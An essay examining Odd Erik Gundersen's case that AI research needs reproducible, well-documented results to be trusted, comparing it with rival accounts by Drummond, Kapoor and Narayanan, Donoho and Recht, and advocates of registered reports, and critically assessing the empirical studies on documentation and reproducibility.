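# Odd Erik Gundersen on reproducibility and trust in AI research and systems

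## Gundersen's argument that AI needs reproducible results to be trusted

Odd Erik Gundersen is a Norwegian computer scientist and an associate professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim. According to NTNU's page *Odd Erik Gundersen*, he is also co-editor in chief of *AI Magazine* and principal AI adviser at the Norwegian Armed Forces' centre for data and AI. He has spent much of his career in industry, building AI for oil drilling, electricity grids and driving schools.

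Since at least 2018, Gundersen has argued that AI researchers document their experiments too poorly for others to reproduce them, and that this reduces trust in the field and slows its progress. Psychologists were the first to recognise a "reproducibility crisis", in which independent teams repeat published experiments and fail to get the same results. Gundersen holds that AI has the same problem, which may seem surprising because AI experiments run on computers, and a computer should do the same thing each time.

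### What an AI experiment consists of

Gundersen treated the subject most fully in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, which he finished in 2020 and the Royal Society published in 2021. His running example is a 2012 experiment in which Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber tested whether neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical weights, could match people at recognising images. Besides the network, the experiment included code to shift, rotate and distort the images; settings such as the length of training; and images from six standard collections. It ran on graphics processors, and experiments of this kind also depend on an operating system and software libraries that other people wrote.

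The program produced a label for every test image, which Gundersen calls the outcome. The researchers computed error rates from the labels, which is the analysis. They then compared those rates with human ones and concluded that the networks were competitive with people on these tests. This last step is the interpretation, and it is the only step where anyone learns something about the world.

Two honest teams can diverge at almost any of these points. A written report leaves out details, so the second team has to guess them. When Tian and colleagues tried to reproduce AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's Go-playing programs, they found that the AlphaGo paper lacked several details they needed. Having the code helps, but results can still vary by chance, because most training starts from random weights and shuffles the data. Rounding can also change the results. A processor rounds after each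 addition, so the order in which parallel additions finish affects the last digits of the sum, and training involves millions of such sums.

### His definition of reproducibility

Gundersen loosened his definition of reproducibility between 2019 and 2021. In a 2019 talk, *How Can We Know It Is Shoulders We Stand On?*, he required an independent team to produce "the same results using the same AI method". The definition he published in 2021 requires only that independent researchers be able to draw the same conclusions from an experiment, working from the documentation its authors shared. He kept this definition in a 2023 essay for the OECD, *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity*. If a team rebuilds a network and gets 94.1% accuracy where the original team got 94.3%, it has failed on a strict reading of the 2019 wording but succeeded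 on the 2021 wording, provided the original claim still stands.

Gundersen defines documentation as everything the authors share: the written report, the code, the data, and details of the software and hardware. Repeatability is weaker than reproducibility and means getting the same output by doing the same thing again, for instance by rerunning the authors' code on their data in the same set-up. He wrote in 2021 that this has "little if any value" when someone else only reruns the code on identical hardware. If the computer and the supporting software differ, he counts the rerun as a reproduction, though a modest one.

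He sorts reproduction studies by what the second team used. An R1 study uses only the report, R2 the report and code, R3 the report and data, and R4 all three. He separately grades how closely the second team's work matched the original, on a scale of three degrees. Gundersen explains the degrees with a classifier of cats and dogs; the numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose a team trains two algorithms, A and B, and tests both on 1,000 photographs. A mislabels 40 and B mislabels 70. A statistical test shows that a gap this large would rarely occur by chance, so the team concludes that A is better. A second team then tries to reproduce the result.

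- The experiment is outcome reproducible if both algorithms give every photograph exactly the label they gave it the first time.
- It is analysis reproducible if the labels come out differently, with A now getting 45 wrong and B 72, and the same statistical test still favours A.
- It is inferentially reproducible if the second team uses a different statistical test, or a measure other than the error rate, and still concludes that A is better. (In 2021 Gundersen called this "interpretation reproducible".)

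Letters and numbers combine into a rating for the whole study. OR4 means that the original report, code and data produced identical output, while IR1 means that a team with only the report reached the same conclusion through its own analysis. The published materials can rule out some ratings. In their 1998 work on recognising handwritten digits, LeCun and colleagues published the report and the images, but not the code or the labels their system gave each image. Anyone who repeats the experiment from those materials is doing an R3 study, but it cannot be rated OR3 because there are no original labels to compare with.

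The scheme is clearer than a bare demand for "the same results", but a second team can only check a conclusion that the first team stated, and authors often fail to state one. Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, apply the scheme to a study by Di Nunzio and Minzoni, who had the original report, code and data but got a performance almost two percentage points away from the published one. Gundersen and his co-authors could not tell whether the new result still supported the original conclusion. Gundersen found that just 5% of papers at leading AI conferences stated a hypothesis explicitly.

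### Easy reruns and hard rebuilds

Rerunning shared code on the same data takes a second team little effort, but getting the same output on another computer shows only that the result does not depend on the first computer. A team with only the report has to write all the code and collect new data. If it reaches the same conclusion, that conclusion does not depend on one program or one dataset.

Rebuilding an AI system can take an impractical amount of computing time. According to teaching slides from NTNU, a single graphics processor would need 15.5 years to generate the 4.9 million practice games for a reconstruction of AlphaZero. Rerunning existing code is easier but often fails. Gundersen (2020), in *The Reproducibility Crisis Is Real*, cites Collberg and Proebsting, who tried to run the code behind 402 experimental papers. They succeeded for 32.3% without contacting the authors and for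 48.3% after contacting them.

Taken literally, this trade-off gives authors a reason to share less. Gundersen came close to saying so in 2021, when he wrote that the less the authors share, the more general the result. But generality seems to come from what the second team changes, and a team that has the code can choose not to use it. As Gundersen points out, the team can also replace one part at a time and check whether the conclusion still holds. Having the code also makes failures easier to interpret. When a rebuild from the report alone fails, the finding may be false, or the report may have left out a setting.

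Gundersen's statements from 2021 and 2023 do not quite agree on how much a successful reproduction proves. In 2021 he held that reproducing an experiment increases trust in its conclusion but does not strengthen belief in the hypothesis, because that takes new and different experiments. For example, physicists tested general relativity by looking for light bending around the Sun and later for galaxies acting as lenses. On this view, repeating either test would make them surer of that test's conclusion but no surer of the theory. In 2023 Gundersen wrote that when a team rebuilds everything, collects new data and gets the same results, "the hypotheses can be trusted more deeply". One could reconcile the two statements by calling a rebuild with new data a new experiment, although in 2021 he called it a reproduction.

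### Six places where results go wrong

Gundersen and colleagues collected 41 choices that can lead a machine-learning study to a false conclusion, and sorted them into six groups.

Three of the groups act mainly on the outcome. Algorithmic factors are the random choices that designers build into training. In 16 identical training runs of one model, Pham and colleagues saw test accuracy range from 9% to 99%. Implementation factors are the software and hardware. Nagarajan and colleagues had a program that gave the same result every time on one graphics processor and a different but equally consistent result on another. Observation factors lie in the data. Gundersen's example, from Torralba and Efros, is a system that fails to recognise coffee mugs because some of the handles point in a different direction.

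Poor choices in study design and evaluation do most of their harm when researchers interpret the results. Cremonesi and Jannach found that many deep-learning papers compared a new method only with other deep-learning methods, which were themselves no better than simpler ones, so the new method could outperform them without advancing the field. In evaluation, a couple of extreme values can shift the mean but not the median, so the choice between them can decide which of two models looks better.

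Documentation is the remaining group, and it affects all the others. Alahmari and colleagues traced one failed reproduction to the manual of Keras, a popular software library. The manual gave one rule for setting a network's starting weights, but the code used a modified version. Anyone who relied on the manual to rebuild the experiment in another library got different results.

Better documentation directly fixes only that last group. An experiment with a weak baseline stays misleading however well its authors describe it, but full documentation lets a reader notice that the baseline is weak, or that the authors tuned their own method for weeks and never tuned the rival's.

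### The argument, premise by premise

Gundersen does not lay his case out as a list. Put together from his essays and talks, it runs roughly like this:

1. Independent researchers need documentation to reproduce an experiment.
2. AI researchers do not supply enough of it.
3. Nobody can rely on a conclusion that independent researchers have been unable to reproduce.
4. False results waste the work of the researchers who build on them.
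5. So trust in AI research falls, and its productivity falls too.

The need for documentation (premise 1) follows partly from Gundersen's definition of reproducibility as something people do from documentation. The premise also includes the claim that more documentation makes success more likely. In 2020 he supported this claim by pointing out that future physicists and chemists spend their first years as students writing detailed laboratory reports. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) have since provided evidence for it in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, where they fully or partly reproduced 86% of the articles that came with code and data, against 33% of those that came with data only.

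He also has evidence that AI papers fall short (premise 2). Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018), in *State of the Art*, surveyed 400 conference papers and found only 20% to 30% of the details they looked for. "It is alarming how poorly top AI research is documented," Gundersen wrote in a 2020 essay. However, the surveyed papers date from 2013 to 2016, and he reports in the same essay that after two other large conferences introduced a voluntary checklist, around 75% of submissions came with code.

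Gundersen offers less support for the claim that unreproduced conclusions are unreliable (premise 3). His 2020 essay opens with polls. In 2016, 1,576 researchers answered a questionnaire on the website of the journal *Nature*; 52% saw a significant reproducibility crisis and 38% a slight one. Gundersen acknowledges that people with strong feelings are more likely to respond. He thinks better of a 2018 survey of 98 people who had volunteered to reproduce papers submitted to an AI conference. Before they began, 22% saw a significant crisis and 49% a slight one. After trying to reproduce the papers, 30% were more convinced of a crisis and 8% were less convinced. Still, both surveys measure researchers' beliefs rather than the number of false findings.

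Gundersen draws on John Ioannidis's 2005 article *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, which lists conditions under which a field will produce many false findings. He finds several of them in AI. New methods often beat old ones by only 0.5% to 1.5%, researchers have great freedom in how they design and analyse a study, and competition is fierce. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion. In 2023 Gundersen also wrote that Ioannidis had suggested that 70% of AI research was irreproducible, but he cites the same 2005 article, which is a general argument drawn mostly from biomedicine. The 70% figure deserves little weight because the article contains no count of AI studies.

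A deeper problem is that Gundersen treats "irreproducible" and "false" as the same property. A true finding can be irreproducible because its authors lost the code, and a false one can come out the same on every rerun. He partly concedes this in 2023, when he writes that getting the same outcome does not rule out that the authors picked datasets on which their method did well. So premise 3 holds best for rebuilds and rather badly for reruns, which are what shared code makes easy.

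Gundersen asserts, usually with an image, that false results waste later work (premise 4). Newton said he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. In a keynote of February 2020, again titled *How can we know it is shoulders we stand on?*, Gundersen showed a slide with the reply that it is more like "standing on each others feet". He had made the point more bluntly in an essay for the Norwegian weekly *Morgenbladet*, which his *Curriculum Vitae* dates to 15 June 2018. Its title, "Vi bruker store ressurser til ingen nytte", means "We are spending large resources to no avail". The idea is plausible, since a doctoral student who spends a year extending a method that never worked has lost the year. But he does not estimate, in either the 2020 or the 2023 essay, how many such years there are or what they cost.

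In his conclusion about trust, Gundersen does not distinguish between trust, which is an attitude people hold, and trustworthiness, which is the quality of a result or system that would justify that attitude. His 2020 statement that "good documentation builds trust in the results" is about how readers feel, while the claim that opens his 2023 essay, that many scientific results cannot be trusted, is about the results themselves. Later in that essay he writes, "Transparent research is easier to trust, as the researchers have nothing to hide." Readers could find transparent research easier to trust even when it is bad. He also states that trust in science is already in decline, but he cites no survey or other source and does not say whether he means the trust of scientists or of the public.

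Nearly all of this concerns trust in findings. Gundersen says much less about trust in working AI systems, though he begins to link the two in the 2023 essay, where he says that an AI agent learns a picture of the world from its data and keeps that picture when deployed.

### Who should do what

In his OECD essay for policymakers, Gundersen argues that individual researchers cannot fix the problem alone, so he assigns work to their institutions as well. He says researchers should design studies that could refute the hypothesis, treat every algorithm in a comparison equally, justify their choice of evaluation, describe the limitations, and share as much as they can, including code and data. Universities and other institutions should train their staff in these practices, check the quality of the work, leave time in projects for those checks, and reward transparent research when they hire.

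Gundersen wants publishers to structure peer review. Most journals let reviewers write whatever they like, whereas the big AI conferences make them fill in forms, and he wants those forms to cover the known sources of irreproducibility. In *On Reproducible AI*, Gundersen, Gil and Aha (2018) proposed a reproducibility checklist, on which authors tell a conference or journal what they documented and shared. Gundersen says it strongly influenced the checklists now used by AAAI and IJCAI, the two conference series he had surveyed, and by the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. He also wants publishers to encourage authors to release code and data, though he does not expect them to enforce it.

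Gundersen leaves enforcement to the funding agencies. He says they should choose evaluators with a record of open research and require open-access publication. Most importantly, they can make the free release of code and data a condition of the grant. He sees less need for them to give outsiders access to the original computers, because a sound result should hold on other hardware. These conditions would not bind a company that pays for its own AI research. In 2020 Gundersen named competitive advantage and privacy as reasons researchers keep data to themselves, and such a company could still withhold its data under every rule he proposes.

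## Other accounts of what makes research trustworthy

Gundersen wants funding agencies to require grant recipients to release their code and data. Other researchers who share his worries instead emphasize new experiments, correct analysis, public competitions, or plans fixed before any results exist.

### Drummond: new experiments instead of reruns

Chris Drummond, a machine-learning researcher at the National Research Council of Canada, has opposed compulsory sharing since 2009. His main example in *Replicability is not Reproducibility* (Drummond, 2009) comes from astronomy. In the 1670s Ole Rømer noticed that the eclipses of Io, a moon of Jupiter, came early when the Earth was moving towards Jupiter and late when it was moving away. He concluded that light takes time to travel. Many astronomers instead attributed the differences to Jupiter's orbit or its interaction with its moons. Most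 of them changed their minds only in 1729, when James Bradley found shifts in the apparent positions of stars that a finite speed of light would explain. Bradley's evidence did not involve Jupiter. If he had timed Io's eclipses again with Rømer's instruments, he would have got the same results, and the doubters could have explained them the same way as before.

Drummond concludes that the more a second experiment differs from the first, the more it can prove. Rerunning the original code therefore proves the least. He thinks its main use is to catch people who never did the experiment, and he doubts there are enough such people to justify the effort.

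Drummond later changed his terms. In 2009 he called a rerun "replicability" and a test like Bradley's "reproducibility". In *Reproducible research* (2017), he calls a rerun "reproducibility" and a test like Bradley's "retestability".

In the later paper, Drummond says more about the drawbacks of requiring code. Reviewers, who are already short of time, would have to run the code as well as read the paper, and he expects they would check that the files work and think less about whether the research is good. Most of the code would go unused, because many papers get few or no citations. He adds that scientists already check the results that matter. When Pons and Fleischmann announced cold fusion in 1989, many researchers tried and failed to reproduce it, and the claim did not last long. Drummond objects to requiring code and data with every paper, but not to public datasets or free software,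 which he uses a lot himself. He admits that he is arguing from intuition rather than data, and says his opponents do the same.

Gundersen concedes much of this. Identical output is the narrowest of his three degrees of success, and he only requires a second team to reach the same conclusion. That is close to Drummond's advice to "replicate the result not the experiment". They differ over what to call Bradley's work. In 2021 Gundersen argued that tests of this kind are more like corroboration, meaning new evidence for a hypothesis, than reproduction. The label matters for policy because a team needs documentation to reproduce an experiment but may not need any to corroborate a hypothesis, just as Bradley did not need Rømer's notebooks.

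Gundersen has the stronger argument for machine learning, which differs from astronomy in that a new experiment usually includes the methods from the old one. Someone who wants to know whether method A still beats method B on different data needs working copies of both. Henderson and colleagues, whom Gundersen cites, found that results varied significantly between implementations of the same algorithm. So a team that gets a negative result without the original code may only have implemented the method badly. Shared code makes the experiments that Drummond wants easier to do.

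In *Reproducible Research*, the biostatistician Roger Peng (2012) also replied to a similar paper by Drummond, writing that he more or less agreed with all its objections but drew "the exact opposite conclusion". In 2006 Peng and two colleagues had called independent replication the standard that all evidence should ultimately meet. But because policymakers act on epidemiological findings, which often concern small effects, the three proposed shared data and software as an attainable minimum. The same reasoning applies to AI systems that cost too much for a second team to train.

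Drummond's point about reviewers is harder to answer. A funder can require researchers to release code without asking reviewers to run it, so their workload need not grow much. But Gundersen also wants reviewers to fill in structured forms, and a tired reviewer can tick every box without thinking about the paper.

### Kapoor and Narayanan: a study can rerun perfectly and be wrong

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, study the use of machine learning in other sciences. Their 2023 paper, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, focuses on studies that use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. The most common fault they found was data leakage, in which the model gets information it should not have and scores too well as a result. In one medical study, researchers predicted which patients had high blood pressure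 using data that included whether each patient took drugs for it.

Kapoor and Narayanan's most detailed case is the prediction of civil wars. Several political scientists had reported that complex models, such as random forests (which pool the answers of many decision trees), far outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 papers in a literature search and kept the 12 that predicted civil war, that tested their models on separate data, and that shared complete code and data. Four of the 12 reported that complex models outperformed logistic regression, and these were the only four that contained leakage. All four had appeared in leading journals.

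Muchlinski and colleagues wrote one of the four. Records about countries have gaps, such as a missing figure for national income, and researchers often fill them with estimates based on the rest of the data. Muchlinski and colleagues filled the gaps in their training and test data together, which can do harm. For example, if the filling procedure takes account of which years had wars, it will replace a missing figure for a war year in the test data with a value typical of war years. A flexible model can learn to recognise such values, and its predictions are then partly based on the answers it is supposed to predict.

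Two of the other teams went wrong by reusing a dataset with the gaps already filled, so sharing data can also spread errors. One of them, Wang, reported that a complex model beat logistic regression by 0.14 on AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen case of war above a randomly chosen case of peace. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex model's lead fell to 0.01 in Wang's paper and disappeared in the other three.

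The 12 papers had other weaknesses. Nine compared models without giving a significance test or measure of uncertainty. Blair and Sambanis reported an AUC of 0.85, but their test data included only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated that the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95.

This is a problem for Gundersen's definition, because the four faulty papers could still count as reproducible. An independent researcher who reran their code should get the published numbers and reach the published conclusions. That would earn an OR4, the rating for identical output from shared code and data. Rebuilding the experiment from the written report might not expose the fault either, since a team that carefully follows a faulty procedure will repeat the fault, and can do so even on new data. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore call a finding reproducible only if the code and data are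 available and the authors analysed the data correctly.

Gundersen could reply that the case also supports him, because the errors came to light only through shared materials. According to *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a Princeton University web page that Kapoor and Narayanan maintain, nobody could have caught them by reading the papers. The two also propose a 21-question form on which researchers explain why their study has no leakage, but they acknowledge that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data. Documentation makes an audit possible, but somebody still has to carry it out, and four teams published in top journals before anyone did.

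The Princeton University page listed 648 affected papers in 30 fields as of May 2024, up from 294 papers in 17 fields in the 2023 article. These counts give no overall error rate, because the list includes only reviews that found problems. The share of affected papers differs widely between reviews, from 18 of 122 in one on brain imaging to all 17 in one on satellite imaging. The definition of leakage is also broad and includes the use of test data that do not represent the population in question, which earlier writers did not call leakage. A paper on the list may still have reached a true conclusion.

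Gundersen has since endorsed much of this by co-writing *REFORMS*, a checklist with 19 authors, released as a preprint (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) and then published in *Science Advances* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2024). The preprint has 32 questions in eight groups. One group covers what Gundersen had long asked for: the data, the code, the computing set-up, instructions, and a script that regenerates every result. Other groups cover which population the claim is about, why the data represent it, how researchers treated missing values, and whether there is leakage.

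So by 2023 Gundersen had endorsed a standard that requires more of a sound study than complete documentation. However, Kapoor and colleagues designed the checklist for scientists who use machine learning. They exclude research that develops new methods, such as a typical paper at the AI conference NeurIPS, and Gundersen writes mostly about that kind of research.

### Donoho and Recht: sharing made machine learning fast

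The Stanford statistician David Donoho has practised open research since at least 1995, when he and Jonathan Buckheit released WaveLab, a package with the complete software behind the figures in their articles. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024), Donoho argues that machine learning advanced so quickly because its researchers share data, share code that anyone can run, and compete in public challenges scored by a fixed metric. He calls the combination "frictionless reproducibility". A newcomer can download the best existing system, run it, change one part and see at once whether the score improves. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, took up the idea in a commentary, *The Mechanics of Frictionless Reproducibility* (2024).

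In the challenges, all contestants usually train on the same data, while the organisers keep the test data secret and publish a ranking. This prevents contestants from tuning a model to the test data, which sharing alone cannot do. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend the arrangement to other sciences for this reason, though they warn that a community can become fixated on a single number.

Gundersen and Donoho both value sharing, but Donoho holds up machine learning as a model for other fields, while Gundersen describes a field in crisis. The disagreement is sharper because Gundersen and Kjensmo found so little documentation in the papers they surveyed from 2013 to 2016, when image recognition was improving rapidly. In 2021 Gundersen himself called the results of deep learning "impressive", and his examples included Go, poker and StarCraft. He must therefore be claiming that AI would have advanced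 faster with better documentation, which he has not measured.

His best evidence comes from studies showing that years of published gains in some areas amounted to much less than they seemed to. Gundersen (2021) cites several of these studies in *The Case Against Registered Reports*. Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 neural methods, all presented at leading conferences, for recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They could reproduce seven with reasonable effort. Simple methods, such as suggesting what similar users liked, often beat six of those seven. Lucic and colleagues found that several variants of a popular image-generating method were not the improvements their inventors had reported.

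Donoho's account can explain most of this. Recommender researchers had public datasets, but each team could choose which to use, how to split them and how hard to tune the older methods it compared against, and nobody acted as referee. Kapoor and Narayanan saw the same pattern in seven of the reviews they collected, where errors persisted on standard datasets, often because a field had not standardized the test data and the performance measure.

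Progress holds up better in image recognition, which did have a shared benchmark. In 2019 Recht and three colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, the best-known image benchmark, by following the original procedure. The accuracy of existing models fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, so the original scores were too high. But the improvement was real, because models that did better on the old test generally did better on the new one too.

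A researcher choosing between methods may need only their ranking to be right, while a political scientist who claims that civil wars are predictable needs the score itself to be right. This difference may be why the same tools could improve quickly in one community and lead to hundreds of faulty papers in others.

Gundersen's claim about wasted work is convincing for areas without a common test, but weak as a description of AI as a whole. That weakness does not prove Donoho's explanation, because computing power, data and money were growing at the same time. Companies such as OpenAI now withhold the code and training data of their leading models, yet the models keep improving, which is a difficulty for both Gundersen and Donoho. Staff at those companies can presumably share with one another, but outsiders can neither rerun nor rebuild the work.

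### Registered reports: fix the plan before the results

Shared code shows the analysis that researchers kept, but may omit those they tried and dropped. Preregistration addresses this by having researchers post their hypothesis, experiment and method of analysis in a public archive before they start. In a registered report, reviewers also assess the plan, and the journal promises to publish the results, whatever they are, if the researchers follow it. Chambers (2019), in *What’s next for Registered Reports?*, argues that the results are the one part of a study that should be beyond a scientist's control. They are also the part that matters most for careers, so scientists have a strong motive to massage them.

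Despite the title of his 2021 column, Gundersen cannot make a case against registered reports. He found from the websites of the 20 top-ranked AI journals that 18 encouraged authors to share code and data but none accepted registered reports. He then rejects the likely excuses. He argues that AI is not mainly theoretical, since 81% of the papers at its top conferences report experiments, and he cites the studies of illusory progress as evidence that it is not already rigorous. He also rejects the idea that registered reports only solve a problem in psychology, because much AI research now involves people and society as well as computers.

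He thinks registered reports make no sense for theory, or for exploratory work that has no hypothesis to test yet. They need two rounds of review, and most AI conferences have a single round with one deadline, so he would leave them to journals. He also exempts novel ideas, for which "getting them published quickly is more important than rigorous evaluation". This is surprising, because he blames competition and haste for false results, and it could exempt a large part of a field that prizes novelty.

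The best reply to these limits is that most of them apply to the extra review, not to the plan. *Don't Interfere with my Art*, a post on the blog *Bayesian Spectacles*, draws this distinction in answer to a critic who thought preregistration burdensome and restrictive. The post describes preregistration as a form of transparency, not a "prison of plans". An author can post a dated plan without waiting for anyone, so preregistration would work with a conference deadline and even for a novel idea. Gundersen explains the difference between the two practices at the start of his column but never considers whether preregistration alone would avoid his objections.

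Enforcement is a bigger problem, which Gundersen does not discuss. An AI researcher with a public dataset can run the experiment before registering the plan, whereas a psychologist cannot know the results before recruiting participants. Registering plans in advance would also require AI researchers to change their habits, because they often design, build and run an experiment all at once. Gundersen says this could amount to inventing the hypothesis after seeing the results. If only 5% of papers at leading conferences state a hypothesis, as he found, most of the others would have little to register.

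Secret test data would be harder to cheat because researchers wouldn't control the score. But they protect only the score, so a team could still test 20 explanations for it and write up the one that worked. A dated plan would show that the team had done this.

| Account | What trust rests on | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Gundersen | Independent researchers reach the same conclusion from the authors' documentation | They reach a different conclusion, or have too little documentation to try |
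| Drummond | Very different experiments support the same idea | The idea does not survive a new kind of test |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Code and data are available and the analysis is correct | An error undermines the finding, even if the code reruns perfectly |
| Donoho and Recht | Anyone can run the method and score it on a common test | Others cannot run it, or it does not improve the score |
| Chambers, on registered reports | Reviewers accept the plan before the results exist | The authors change the hypothesis or analysis to suit the results |

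## Whether better documentation makes AI results reproducible

Gundersen's case depends on documentation more than any rival account does. If results are no easier to reproduce when authors share more, his checklists and funding conditions mostly add paperwork. He began testing this in 2018 by counting what papers disclose, and only later tried to reproduce any of them.

### The 2018 survey

Gundersen and Kjensmo drew their 400 papers equally from two AAAI and two IJCAI conferences, and 325 of the papers reported experiments. They checked each of these for 16 details: five about the method, four about the data and seven about the experiment, such as the settings, the hardware and the code. They averaged the results in three ways, from a lenient score covering only the method to a strict one covering all 16 details. The averages were 26%, 25% and 24%, and no paper had every detail.

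Code was especially rare. Gundersen and three co-authors later re-examined the same 325 papers for a much larger study, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026). They counted 29 papers that shared code for the method and 18 that shared code for the experiment.

Some of the 16 details depend more on how a paper is worded than on what it discloses. Gundersen and Kjensmo gave credit for a problem, goal or hypothesis only if the paper explicitly named it, so a paper could describe its problem clearly and score zero for it. They chose this rule to keep the survey quick and objective. A second team can rebuild an experiment without a sentence labelled "research question" but will struggle without the settings.

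Gundersen and Kjensmo concluded, without trying to reproduce any of the papers, that documentation practices "render most of the reported research results irreproducible". In 2025, Gundersen and colleagues wrote that the survey had indirectly estimated the reproducibility of AAAI and IJCAI research at 26%. That figure is the average share of details that authors documented, which doesn't measure what share of the papers a second team could reproduce.

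In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?* (2025), Raff, Benaroch and colleagues reviewed 101 papers on scientific rigour in AI. They listed the 2018 survey among articles that recommend ways to achieve reproducibility "without evidence of effect", along with two papers by Drummond and one that Raff co-wrote. The criticism of the survey is fair, because the link between documentation and reproducibility was an assumption in it.

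### Trying to reproduce 22 papers

Gundersen and colleagues published their first direct test of the link between documentation and reproducibility at the same 2025 conference as Raff's review. They selected the ten most cited experimental AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, then dropped eight, including the AlphaGo paper, because they needed new data or special hardware. They found the original code and data for seven of the remaining 22 papers and only the data for the other 15. They spent at most 40 hours on each paper and did not contact its authors.

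Most papers contained several experiments, which the team attempted one at a time. They called a paper a success if every experiment they finished gave the original output or supported the original conclusion, a partial success if only some did, and a failure if none did. If they finished no experiments, they recorded no result.

| What the authors shared | Success | Partial success | Failure | No result |
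|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data (7 papers) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only (15 papers) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

If partial successes count, the success rates were 86% with code and data and 33% with data only. This is the best evidence for Gundersen's link, but the samples are small. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 49% to 97% and from 15% to 58%. Fisher's exact test, calculated here from the published counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.06, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 6% of the time if sharing code made no difference. If only full successes count, the results are 5 of 7 with code and data and 1 of 15 with data only, and the p-value falls to about 0.004.

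The team finished every experiment in only three of the 22 papers, so even a full success can rest on little evidence. A paper by Saad and colleagues counts as a success based on one experiment out of ten, and three of the five data-only failures also rest on a single experiment. A data-only paper by Akay and Karaboga counts as a partial success with one match and seven mismatches out of 68 experiments.

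The five papers with no result also count as failures in the 33%, although the team ran out of time on three of them. Without those five, the data-only rate is 50%.

The preprint and the published version classify some papers differently. The preprint's results table lists a 2014 paper by Chen and colleagues as a failure, even though none of the experiments Gundersen's team finished from it had failed. That would have made the success rate for papers with code and data 5 of 7. The published table lists the paper as a success, which fits the team's definition and the reported rate of 86% (6 of 7).

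The 40-hour limit matters too. Edward Raff, who led the review above, had earlier spent several years rebuilding the algorithms in 255 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code. He reproduced 63.5% of them, almost twice the data-only rate in the 2025 study. Gundersen and colleagues point out that Raff chose papers relevant to his own software library, so he knew the methods and got better with practice. They add that his rate rose to 84% when he contacted the authors. A researcher with enough time, expertise and help from the authors can apparently reproduce results with much less documentation.

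Raff has since proposed treating reproduction as a question of how much time and effort it takes, rather than a yes or no. The 2025 result makes sense on that view. Shared code saves a second team weeks of work, and with a 40-hour limit, a reproduction that needs those extra weeks counts as a failure.

Sharing code and data doesn't guarantee reproducibility either. Arvan, Pina and Parde tried to reproduce eight language-processing papers that came with both, and succeeded with only 25%. Gundersen and colleagues' figure of 86% may be higher partly because they picked famous papers and partly because they had a generous rule for partial success.

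The study also cannot show that sharing caused the successes. Careful researchers may be more likely both to share their code and to get results that hold up. Having the code presumably helps people repeat a computation, but 22 papers are not enough to separate that effect from the effect of careful research.

### Which details mattered

The team recorded 69 problems of 20 kinds. The most common kind, an ambiguous description of how the authors had implemented the method or experiment, affected 12 of the 22 papers. Gundersen had already shown a list of such problems in the slides of *MetaEval Keynote* (2020).

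Gundersen and colleagues were surprised to find that badly documented code was not associated with failure to reproduce results. Missing parts, unclear versions and poor explanations seemed not to matter as long as the authors had shared some readable code. Two papers came with only compiled code, which can be run but not read by people, and the team reproduced neither.

This finding is weaker than it looks. A team can only notice that code is badly documented if it has the code, and six of the seven papers with code were at least partly reproduced, so bad code documentation could coincide with only one failure. The same effect produced a misleading result about random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. Four papers left them out, and the team reproduced all four, so a statistical model treated the omission as one of the strongest signs of success. Leaving out a seed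 doesn't help reproduction, but people find the omission by reading code, so it indicates that a paper's code was available.

That model is weak evidence in any case. The team fitted it to 22 papers, using 20 kinds of problem as predictors, and then tested it on the same 22 papers, so its 91% accuracy was almost guaranteed.

The evidence on data is somewhat stronger. In five papers, the dataset named did not match the version online, and four papers did not explain how the data had been divided for training and testing. The team could not reproduce any of these papers. If the mismatches had nothing to do with failure, the chance that all five would be among the 11 unsuccessful papers is about 2%. With 20 kinds of problem examined, one such result could still be a coincidence, but training or testing on different data is an obvious reason for a second team to get different results.

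### The 2026 estimate

Coakley and colleagues studied 56,800 papers rather than 22, covering everything in the main tracks of five leading AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to check each paper for seven details, including open code and open data. They developed the model's instructions using the 400 papers from the 2018 survey, then labelled 160 randomly chosen papers by hand. The model's labels matched theirs for open code in 93% of those papers and for open data in 94%.

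Among papers reporting experiments, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. The share with neither fell from 29% to 4%. A paper counted as having open code if it mentioned a link to the code. Nobody checked whether the links work or the code is complete, so the share of papers with usable code and data is probably lower. Still, Gundersen's complaint that AI researchers document their work badly was much truer in 2014 than in 2024.

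Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. To get the 2024 figure, they took the 64% of papers with code and data and the 27% with data only, and multiplied each by the success rate from the 2025 study:

0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.64

For 2014 the same sum is 0.11 × 0.86 + 0.57 × 0.33 ≈ 0.28.

The estimate for tens of thousands of papers depends on attempts to reproduce 22 famous ones, the newest from 2016. The 2024 figure would be about 35% if both success rates were at the bottom of their confidence intervals, and about 78% if both were at the top. Coakley and colleagues call the estimate "highly uncertain".

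The formula also counts every paper with closed data as irreproducible, since those papers add nothing to the sum but remain in the total. Their share fell from 32% to 9%, which alone raises the estimate. Excluding papers with closed data, the same method gives a rise from about 42% to 70%.

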